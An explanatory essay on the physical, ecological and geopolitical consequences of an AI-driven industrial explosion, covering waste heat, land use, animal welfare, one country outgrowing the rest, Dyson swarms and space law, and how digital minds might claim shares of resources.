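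### Why solar power on the ground adds less heat

Nuclear and fossil fuels add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel uses sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale desert that reflects 30 of them. A black panel absorbs all 100, so the Earth gains 30 units of heat. A perfectly efficient panel would deliver 100 units of electricity, so the added heat would be 0.3 times the useful energy. This is the ideal case in the formula Balbi and Lingam derive, and they stress that real panels would do worse. A panel that is 25% efficient delivers 25 units of electricity for the same 30 units of added heat. A nuclear plant gives off about 75 units of heat in all to deliver 25 units of electricity, so the panel adds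 less than half as much heat. Over dark ground that reflects only 10 units of sunlight, the panel would add 10 units of heat instead of 30.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe". That is roughly true of small installations but not of panels covering whole deserts. The paper also opposes halting AI's growth, partly because AI could save more energy in the rest of the economy than it uses. But AI cannot save more than the 20 terawatts people use now, and after a few doublings the new machines would use many times that.

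### Land and wild animals

Solar power reduces the heat problem but takes a lot of land. A sunny place receives about 200 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. After losses from the panel, dust and wiring, about 40 watts remain as electricity. Producing 20 terawatts this way would take 500,000 square kilometers, about the area of Spain. Producing 1,200 terawatts would take 30 million square kilometers, about the area of Africa, or a fifth of all land. Fewer than three doublings after that, panels would cover every continent. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, this happens by about 2100.

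In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests harvesting 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would give each person about a million watts. That could run 50,000 AI minds as energy-efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each use as much energy as a human body. But with panels that produce 40 watts per square meter, harvesting even 5% would take more area than all the land on Earth. Panels twice as efficient would still cover about three-quarters of the land, unless many of them were at sea.

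Owners who wanted to spare the land could use nuclear power, which takes up little space but adds all the heat it produces to the Earth. They could also move industry off the planet, which would avoid both the land use and the heat. If industry kept growing on the ground for long enough, wild animals would lose either their habitat or the climate they need.

Mines would spread too. They now occupy about 100,000 square kilometers, and 64 times that area would be larger than the Amazon rainforest. Better methods might need less land, but miners use up the richest ores first, and when the metal content of ore halves, they have to dig twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. High mining costs would do little to protect wildlife. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output, so the economy could pay far more for metals and hardly slow down.

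People would also use more land directly. If every person alive had a one-acre lot, the lots would cover about 33 million square kilometers. Skylarks can nest in a large garden, but tigers need many square kilometers of connected forest.

The same technology could free a lot of land. Farms and pastures cover almost half of the world's habitable land, and most of that area feeds livestock. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that farmland could shrink by 76%, or about 31 million square kilometers, if people stopped eating animal products. AI could help achieve part of that reduction through better crops or cheap meat substitutes. American farmers have nearly tripled their output since 1948 on less land, and forests have returned to much of New England.

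However, freed land becomes habitat only if nobody takes it for another use. New England's fields became forest because farmers had abandoned them and few other people wanted them. In an industrial explosion, solar farm owners would want such land. Panels generating 1,200 terawatts would need almost exactly the area freed in Poore and Nemecek's scenario, so six doublings of energy use could take all of it.

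Wildlife therefore needs legal protection more than it needs efficient farms. Reserves and other protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land, and in 2022 nearly all governments agreed to aim for 30% by 2030. Setting aside half of the Earth's land would halve the largest solar economy that could fit on it. That is an enormous loss in terawatts, but it is only one doubling of growth. People who were already a hundred times richer might not miss it, but a government worried about falling behind its rivals might.

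Habitat loss is also the hardest of these harms to undo. An economy of this size could plant new forests, but it could not bring back insect species that died out before anyone had described them. Governments would have to protect habitats before industry expanded into them, while the land was still cheap.

Some philosophers doubt that fewer wild animals would be worse for the animals themselves. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two offspring per pair live long enough to replace their parents. Most of the rest starve or get eaten very young. If those short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a smaller population might mean less suffering. Nobody knows how much a young cod can feel, and the argument is weaker for elephants, which raise few calves and care for them for years. People who value species and wild places for their own sake would also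 still have reason to object to losing them.

### Farmed animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens and mostly from factory farms. The average American eats nearly three times as much meat as the average person worldwide. If an industrial explosion brought everyone to American living standards and they ate as Americans do now, the number of animals killed could nearly triple.

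Automation would also make factory farms cheaper to run. In Ezhou, China, a company has put up two 26-story buildings designed to produce 1.2 million pigs a year, and robots could build and run thousands more. Cameras that detect sick animals early would prevent some suffering, but they could also let owners pack the animals closer together.

The argument that AI would end factory farming is mainly about cost. Animals use most of the energy in their feed to stay alive. Alon Shepon and colleagues estimated in 2016 that American chicken contains about 13% of the calories that the birds ate, and beef about 3%. If solar farms and data centers bid up the price of land, the price of meat would rise faster than the price of bread. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that microbes fed with solar electricity could yield about ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop. Companies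 can already grow small amounts of meat from animal cells, though at a high price. Some animal advocates argue that engineers who could build a self-copying factory could certainly grow chicken meat for less than it costs to raise chickens.

They are probably right about the cost, but a cheaper substitute may not be enough. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cell-grown meat in 2024, before ordinary shops sold it, with support from some ranchers. Some people will also want meat from a real animal, just as some want art made by a human. Higher prices would not deter them much if their incomes had risen 100-fold. If demand fell to 5% of today's level, farmers would still kill about 4 billion land animals a year.

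Animal farming could also expand before meat substitutes are ready, because robots can build barns as soon as they can build factories, whereas a substitute has to match the taste of meat and get regulatory approval. For several years, people could be much richer while meat still came from animals. Animals that lived and died in those years would gain nothing from a later switch to substitutes, and nobody could compensate them.

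Laws could shorten that period, since a rich society can easily afford to treat animals better. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012. But Europeans eat far more meat than people in most poorer countries, and growing wealth has so far increased the number of farmed animals faster than laws have improved their lives.

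## One country outgrowing the rest, on Earth and in the solar system

A country whose automated industry pulled far enough ahead could dominate the others without attacking anyone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". People who worry about such a lead usually expect it to come from weapons. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether economic growth could produce one by itself. The leading country's AI would do what its owners wanted, and the country might break no treaty, but everyone else could permanently lose their say in world affairs.

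### Why a lead might widen

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, one that starts out eight times as large stays eight times as large. The same is true if both double every year, so fast growth alone doesn't produce a dominant country.

Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He expects this once AI and robots can do all the work, because an economy can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. Davidson illustrates the idea with this formula:

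Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k · Y0 · t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, and t is the number of years since the start. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current size, so an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
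|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The two economies start out growing at 2% and 1% a year. By year 49 the larger is growing at a rate of 100% a year and the smaller at 2%. The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it must stop describing anything real before then. Davidson's argument only requires the acceleration to last until economies double every couple of years. He thinks they could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

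### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson considers four objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading and all other countries formed a bloc, the bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of the world's output, alone or with allies.

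The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half on its own, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States now produces about $1 for every $3 produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce $8 for every $3, or a little over 70% of the total. But Britain started from a tiny share and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, so its history is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to more than half.

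The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterward, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its lead. Davidson is probably right that losing trade would make outgrowing the world harder but not impossible, though voters might not accept even two years of shortages for the sake of dominance.

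### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes a third objection much more seriously, which is that the leader has to invent new technology while other countries can copy it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting methods that already existed.

AI has been easy to copy so far. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built one, using and improving on American training methods. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to. To copy robots or chips, a rival needs only a few of them to take apart.

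The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German factory's owners might keep most of the profit. To stop the technology from spreading this way, the US government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might make those sales instead.

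How much copying helps depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose a follower is always one year behind the leader. If both economies double every year, the follower has half the leader's output, but if both double every month, it has only 1/4,096. Copying would have to speed up as growth does to keep the gap from widening, and it might, since followers would have AI too. But in a very fast-growing world, keeping its secrets for a year could be enough for a leader to far outgrow the rest.

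Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He can imagine a small group that had seized power in a coup doing this by using obedient AI to run the government and block foreign sales. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

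### Whether the winners would turn on one another

The last objection resembles Hanson's argument that thieves endanger their own property. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts that this would stop them. Members of a bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives them no reason to split again. If a single country outgrew the others, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away. The members might also use AI to make promises they couldn't later break, or take the risk, as people who stage coups do.

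Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and equipment. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first thought growth that fast was unlikely, since he expects a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do every job. He later decided it was more plausible, because a company might have much more capable AI by then. However, the government would have strong reasons to step in.

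### When early leads last

The objection about copying comes down to whether a lead grows faster than it leaks away. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organization RAND, builds a model of this contest between a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. It measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader is twice as far along and a gap of 1.39 means four times. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the simplest version is:

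change in x per year = p · x + b · z

change in z per year = r · x + q · z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use. If copying shrinks the gaps, p and q are negative. Wider use improves a bloc's AI by an amount that depends on b, and better AI increases use by an amount that depends on r. When p and q are negative, the gaps still widen if b · r is greater than p · q.

Suppose copying alone would shrink each gap by 20% a year, so that p · q is 0.04. If b and r are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps halve about every seven years. If b and r are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps grow by 10% a year. A leader that was twice as far along is four times as far along after seven years, even though the others copy it as fast as before.

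In the model, a shortage of chips and data centers can increase the leader's advantage, because the richer bloc can afford to add more hardware, which lets it use more AI and get richer still.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. In about 21% of the runs, the lead was the kind that fades. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the other 28%, the gap was the kind that widens, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from about 42% to 60%, but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

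These figures depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for p, so they should not be read as odds. When p is positive, better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it. Sytsma drew p evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of all runs. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest, so p was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the gap. Someone should therefore expect extreme dominance to be common only if they think self-improvement will outpace copying.

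The study is more informative about how long a follower can wait before acting. In one test, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Medium-strength restrictions prevent the hundredfold gap in only 6% of runs with self-improving AI, but in about two-thirds of runs without it. Earlier action works better in both cases. But a country five times poorer than the leader can impose such restrictions only if it controls something the leader needs.

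The model leaves out wars and alliances and assumes that AI stays under control. Sytsma takes no position on whether a country with 100 times the income of its rivals would rule them.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no developer of the most advanced AI. Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) calls these 193 countries the "periphery" and argues that the better AI works for the countries that build it, the worse the periphery's position could get.

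AI can harm people in a country that doesn't have it if their competitors abroad do. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for politicians who promise to tax the companies responsible, but a textile worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to an automated factory in Texas can't vote in American elections, and her government can't tax the factory.

Access to the best models may also depend on the US government. Leicht reports that no firm or government outside the United States was on the list of users when Anthropic first released Claude Mythos in April 2026, and that the US government resisted a wider release. He adds that the Trump administration later used export controls that effectively cut off global access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

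A delay of two months matters little if a factory needs two years to start making a new product. It matters more in cyberattacks or financial trading, where a model has to beat the other side's model. Leicht expects such delays to matter more as the world speeds up, and companies a few months behind the leaders to fall further back as computing power gets more expensive.

In his scenario, people on the periphery don't become poor by today's standards. Their economies keep growing, but their exports buy a shrinking share of what the world produces. Governments may make this worse by shutting out American AI to protect local companies. Firms that have to use inferior AI then become less competitive, so they need protection too, and rejoining the world economy gets harder every year. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a while and then competed successfully, but they were growing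 faster than the rest of the world.

Leicht treats the loss as mainly one of power and relative wealth, but people on the periphery could also lose some of what they have now. Suppose two groups of countries have equal incomes and each buys half of the world's copper. One group's income then doubles while the other's grows 100-fold. If both still spend the same fraction of their income on copper and the supply can't grow, the slower-growing group's share falls from 50% to about 2%. Countries that export copper would benefit, like the landlords in the fishing village, but those that import their metals or food would not.

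Leicht advises countries to trade what they have for access to AI models while they still have it. They can offer sites and electricity for American data centers in return for a guaranteed share of the models that run there. They can also hold on to what the AI economy can't do without, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips, or German and Japanese manufacturing skill. He also estimates that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, though he doubts their treasuries would pay for it.

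Davidson's example of a German factory suggests that countries with a lot of industry have a stronger position than Leicht fears, at least at first. Neither argument is much reassurance for countries with few factories and nothing scarce to sell. Leicht admits that low- and middle-income countries often have fewer options.

### How space could make a lead permanent

On Earth, a lead in technology should eventually shrink. Once the leader has invented nearly everything that can be invented, other countries can catch up. Each country's output then depends on how much land, energy and material it has. A country with a tenth of the world's resources might produce 90% of the world's output for a while, but its share would later fall back toward a tenth.

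The leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody has claimed. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest goes into empty space. If a country took control of 90% of that energy while it was ahead, it would keep 90% after everyone had the same technology, and its share of the Earth would hardly matter.

Davidson is unsure whether space would also increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries saw the danger and hurried to claim their part. In that case, space would make an existing lead permanent but would not create one. The outcome depends largely on how fast a country could build in space and how much an early start would help.

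### A timetable for a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate how long it would take to build one from the planet Mercury. Mercury is rich in metal, has weak gravity and is close to the Sun. Machines there would launch rock into space, other machines would turn it into collectors, and the collectors would send power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

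Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches the planet as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. Processing the material and moving it into orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square meter of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so 300 watts lift about a ton a year. Half of this is usable, and a square meter of new collector needs about 4 kilograms, so each square meter supplies the material for about 130 more each year.

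*Eternity in six hours* estimates that dismantling Mercury completely would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The swarm of solar collectors would return no energy for the first five years, then grow in large jumps that gradually merge into smooth growth. Its collecting area has to double about 55 times to reach full size, so each doubling takes about seven months on average. In a recorded talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong guesses that people could build the first square kilometer of collectors in about 15 years if the whole world wanted to.

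*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique on a pseudonymous blog, points out that the machines would melt. If all the Sun's power went to Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. By the blog's method, lifting the whole planet would take more than 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years if the machines had to stay below 2,000 kelvin.

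This objection is strong against the 31-year timetable but weak against fast construction in general. The swarm in the timetable has reflectors about half a millimeter thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think most of a reflector could be a film one five-hundredth as thick. A swarm that used only 1% of Mercury would need less than 2% of the lifting energy, which would cut the 850 years to about 14. The blog also suggests mining asteroids, which are cold and easy to launch material from. The whole asteroid belt has a little less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

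A country also wouldn't need a full swarm to dominate the others. Even if Mercury's surface could get no hotter than 1,000 kelvin, it could radiate about 200,000 times as much power as people now use. A country that reached this limit would already have far more energy than anyone could produce on Earth.

### What an early start is worth

JordanStone, who writes about space governance on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects the country or company that starts first to have a large advantage. Building a thousandth of a swarm takes 45 of the 55 doublings needed for a full one, or more than 80%. With collectors that are one-third efficient, that thousandth would supply about 6 billion times as much energy as people now use.

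Suppose two countries start with equal solar arrays and both double them every seven months until they have taken all the sunlight. If one starts a year earlier, it ends up with about 77% of the sunlight. A two-year lead gives it more than 90%, and a four-year lead about 99%. An early start alone could therefore produce the lopsided result that Davidson was unsure about.

However, a late starter can make up for lost time by starting bigger. In four years, the first mover's array would grow about 64 to 116 times larger, depending on whether it doubles every eight months or every seven. If the first array cost $500 million, a rival could match it four years later for between $32 billion and $58 billion, which a large government could afford. After ten years, the cost would be at least $16 trillion. So others would have several years to respond, if they noticed and had the necessary technology.

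JordanStone suggests that the builder might pass its project off as asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. Critics of the idea reply that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo program, which would be hard to hide. They also doubt that any country able to build a swarm would wait a year while another country started building one.

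The first mover might try to keep others on the ground by releasing sand or ball bearings into orbit after its own rockets had left, so that later rockets would hit them. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that this could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites but probably couldn't stop rockets from passing through, especially if they carried better shielding. The paper doesn't rule out other ways to block launches. The builder of a swarm of solar collectors could also shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun.

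Davidson suspects that growth on Earth would already have settled who was dominant by the time anyone built much in space. JordanStone partly agrees, and guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70% of who controls the long-term future, and the contest for the solar system about 30%. He also guesses that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. It lets every country explore and use space, but forbids countries to appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do there, and countries keep their rights over the objects they launch.

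The treaty leaves open whether a company owns what it mines from an asteroid. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets Americans own, use and sell the resources they extract, though it disclaims sovereignty over the asteroid itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. A 1979 agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

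The Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles that the United States launched in 2020, adopt the American position that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. More than 50 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. Signatories may also announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. A 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that bases and safety zones could give whoever comes first a lasting hold on the best places. Only a few sites near the Moon's south pole have both good light and nearby ice.

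A company that wanted to build a swarm could therefore find some legal support for every step. It could mine an asteroid, own the metal, make collectors from it and keep its rights over them in orbit. It would never have to claim any territory, yet nobody else could use the sunlight its collectors caught. Taking most of the Sun's output might count as appropriation "by any other means", but no court has ruled on anything like it. Dismantling a planet would be harder to reconcile with the treaty, since it would leave nothing of it for other countries to explore or use.

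### Proposals for sharing the solar system

Under these rules, whoever takes a resource first will probably hold it indefinitely, an outcome that Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls "seizers keepers". Forethought would prefer that countries delay large-scale use of space until they have agreed on how to divide it, perhaps by banning some uses or requiring international approval. To avoid holding back today's small projects, the restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% the size of the Earth's. *How to make the future better*, a shorter essay on the same ideas, suggests pressing for a common reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes such seizures clearly illegal.

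Both delay and sharing have precedents. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze all territorial claims on the continent, and a later agreement banned mining there. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reserves a place in geostationary orbit for every member country's satellites, including countries that have never launched one. But nobody had found an easy way to make large profits in Antarctica, and reserving an orbital slot takes little from the leading countries.

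The leading country could also share the solar system while giving up little. If it kept 99.9% of the Sun's output and divided the rest equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 46 trillion watts, more than twice what all of humanity uses now. The winners could then compensate the losers many times over, at least in energy.

Even so, they may not want to after they have won. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares the problem to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterward. If the United States and China each thought they had an even chance of getting the whole solar system, both might prefer a guaranteed half, because the second half would add little to a fortune that large. Once one was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to sign. 80,000 Hours' *Space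 governance* similarly suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that are not yet urgent.

An early deal could also make a bad division permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights in space. Everyone in that scenario is rich by today's standards, but some people buy up other people's galaxies and there is a lasting underclass. Forethought therefore recommends agreements that expire unless countries renew them. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and settled the final terms nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the US-led project.

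Any such agreement needs someone who can enforce it. While a swarm is still a few square kilometers of panels, other countries can threaten to withhold chips, cut off trade or shoot down rockets. If the agreement expired after the leader had billions of times as much energy as everyone else, the others would have to rely on its goodwill for a new one.

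## Digital minds and their claims on resources

Some future machines might have interests of their own, but proposals for sharing the solar system usually divide it among countries or people and treat machines as their property. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain. If such minds exist, many philosophers would say that their well-being matters for its own sake, as an animal's does. They would need chips and electricity to keep running, and might have as strong a claim to them as a person has to food.

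Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could have much stronger claims on resources than people do. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more happiness from people's sacrifices than they lose by making them. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much total well-being as possible, which seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. They think engineers could eventually build one.

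### How a digital mind could get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways to become a super-beneficiary. One is a low cost of living, since digital minds don't need food, houses or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

Digital minds could also benefit from more resources by running faster. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware could think thousands of times faster than a person. Doubling its speed takes about twice as much hardware, so a fast mind gets no more experience per dollar than a slow one. But it can keep benefiting from extra money long after a person can't. Someone with 1,000 times the average income still experiences only one year per year, while a digital mind could use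 that income to experience 1,000 years in the same time.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and habituation, and engineers could loosen those limits. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could perhaps design minds with pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

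If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind that wants something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some philosophers would not count satisfying that wish as well-being, but a designer could also make minds that want friendship and knowledge, and supply both in virtual reality using few resources. Minds with stronger wishes than any human's are harder to make sense of, because there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of wishes across minds.

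Other philosophers think a good life consists of things like achievement, virtue and friendship. A digital mind could have more of these too, since it might never lose interest in a project or forget a friend. The size of a mind could also matter. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most well-being from a given amount of energy. A few giant minds would produce the most if well-being grows faster than energy use as minds get larger, and a huge number of tiny ones would if it grows more slowly.

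*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique from Arb Research, argues that the remaining route, fast copying, doesn't fit the definition. If digital minds greatly outnumber people, they may produce most of the world's well-being, but that doesn't show that any of them gets more well-being from a kilowatt-hour than a person does. The objection is correct, and it matters to a utilitarian deciding who should get the next kilowatt-hour. It matters less for crowding out, because votes and welfare payments depend on the number of claimants, not on how efficiently they turn resources into well-being.

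According to the critique, some of the other routes are also doubtful. A mind that never got bored might do nothing but repeat one pleasure forever. And Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to run.

Rough estimates of the energy needed to run a digital mind vary widely. Human energy use averages about 2,500 watts per person. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second using 700 watts. If a human brain also performs 10^15, one person's share of energy could run three digital minds. If a brain performs 10^18, the highest estimate Restrepo cites, a single digital mind would need 1,000 chips and as much energy as 280 people use. But a human brain needs only about 20 watts, and computers that efficient could run 125 minds on one person's share.

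Experts mostly don't expect super-beneficiaries soon. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and a 50% chance that someone will create one by 2050. If the first one arrives by 2040, the median respondent expected minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for well-being to account for 7.5% of all digital well-being ten years later. Some thought such minds would need further breakthroughs, and others saw no commercial reason to build them. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, which makes their doubts about super-beneficiaries more telling.

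### How peaceful newcomers could crowd people out

The same respondents expected the number of digital minds to grow fast. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans.

The human population took almost 50 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion. If a million digital minds doubled in number every year, they would reach 8 billion in 13 years. The world's computers, at about 10^21 operations a second, could already run a million minds if each needed 10^15 operations a second. A billion minds would take 1,000 times as much computing power. Caviola and Saad cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows 4.6-fold a year and that software becomes three times as efficient each year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take less than three years,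 although the world's total stock of chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs. Growth could stop early if governments banned digital minds or few customers wanted them.

Shulman and Bostrom, like Barnett, expect copying to push wages down to the cost of running one more AI worker. Both people and digital minds could then need support.

Suppose a government collects $80 trillion a year and divides it equally among 8 billion people, so each gets $10,000. If 72 billion digital minds become citizens and revenue stays the same, each citizen gets $1,000. That would easily support a digital mind that costs $50 a year to run, but many people could not live on it. If every citizen also has one vote, people would cast a tenth of the votes, and digital minds could rewrite the tax code and the property laws. Equal payments and votes would be enough to cause this, even if no digital mind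 were hostile to people.

The Arb Research critique replies that fair payments need not be equal. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A government could likewise give each person $5,000 and each digital mind $50. In the example, this would cost $43.6 trillion, well within the $80 trillion budget. But the payments would use up the whole budget once there were 800 billion digital minds, which would take fewer than four more doublings. Paying according to need therefore only delays the problem unless tax revenue grows as fast as the number of minds.

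A government that tried to do the most good with each dollar would help humans even less, because the $5,000 that keeps one person alive for a year could run a digital mind for a century.

### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing the world's resources. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and that each 1% of resources gives humans one unit of well-being.

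| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99,990 |

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: give everything to humans, give everything to digital minds, or give digital minds 99.99% and humans the rest. A simple utilitarian prefers giving everything to digital minds, even though people would die out once they were no longer useful. By that standard, the split is 99.99% as good, and giving everything to humans is far worse. Shulman and Bostrom guess that ordinary people would find the split at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so rich. They recommend the split as a compromise that does well under both standards. A person unsure which moral theory is right could also choose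 it as a hedge.

Rights-based views judge a division mainly by how it comes about. On most of them, giving away one's own property is generous but not required, and taking other people's property is wrong even if it raises total well-being. They therefore reject B unless people agree to it. But they don't simply support A, because digital minds could have rights too, including a right to keep what they earn. If those minds came to own nearly everything through honest work and trade, a rights-based view might allow C. Rights-based views also give less guidance about how to divide sunlight and asteroids that nobody owns yet.

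Some rights-based theories derive rights from a bargain that everyone could accept. Under these theories, humans might be entitled to a large share of resources because of their power, but they would lose that justification if digital minds became more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this reasoning comes close to "might makes right".

People could avoid the choice by never creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, nobody has a duty to create digital minds, and people have a reason not to if it would leave them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give people no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb Research critique replies that someone can reject the strict version and still deny that creating happy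 people is good in itself. This is a fair reply, but it applies only until the minds exist, because they are then among the people whom Narveson wanted to make happy.

The claim that C is 90% as good as A for humans is weaker than it looks. If the resources were the Sun's whole output, each person would get about 4.6 trillion watts under C and 46,000 trillion under A. Starting from the 100 watts that a human body uses, that is about 35 doublings under C and 49 under A. If every doubling adds the same amount to well-being, C is only 73% as good as A. It would be 90% as good if extra wealth mattered less than this to people who were already rich, but Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that people might find new and expensive ways to be happy.

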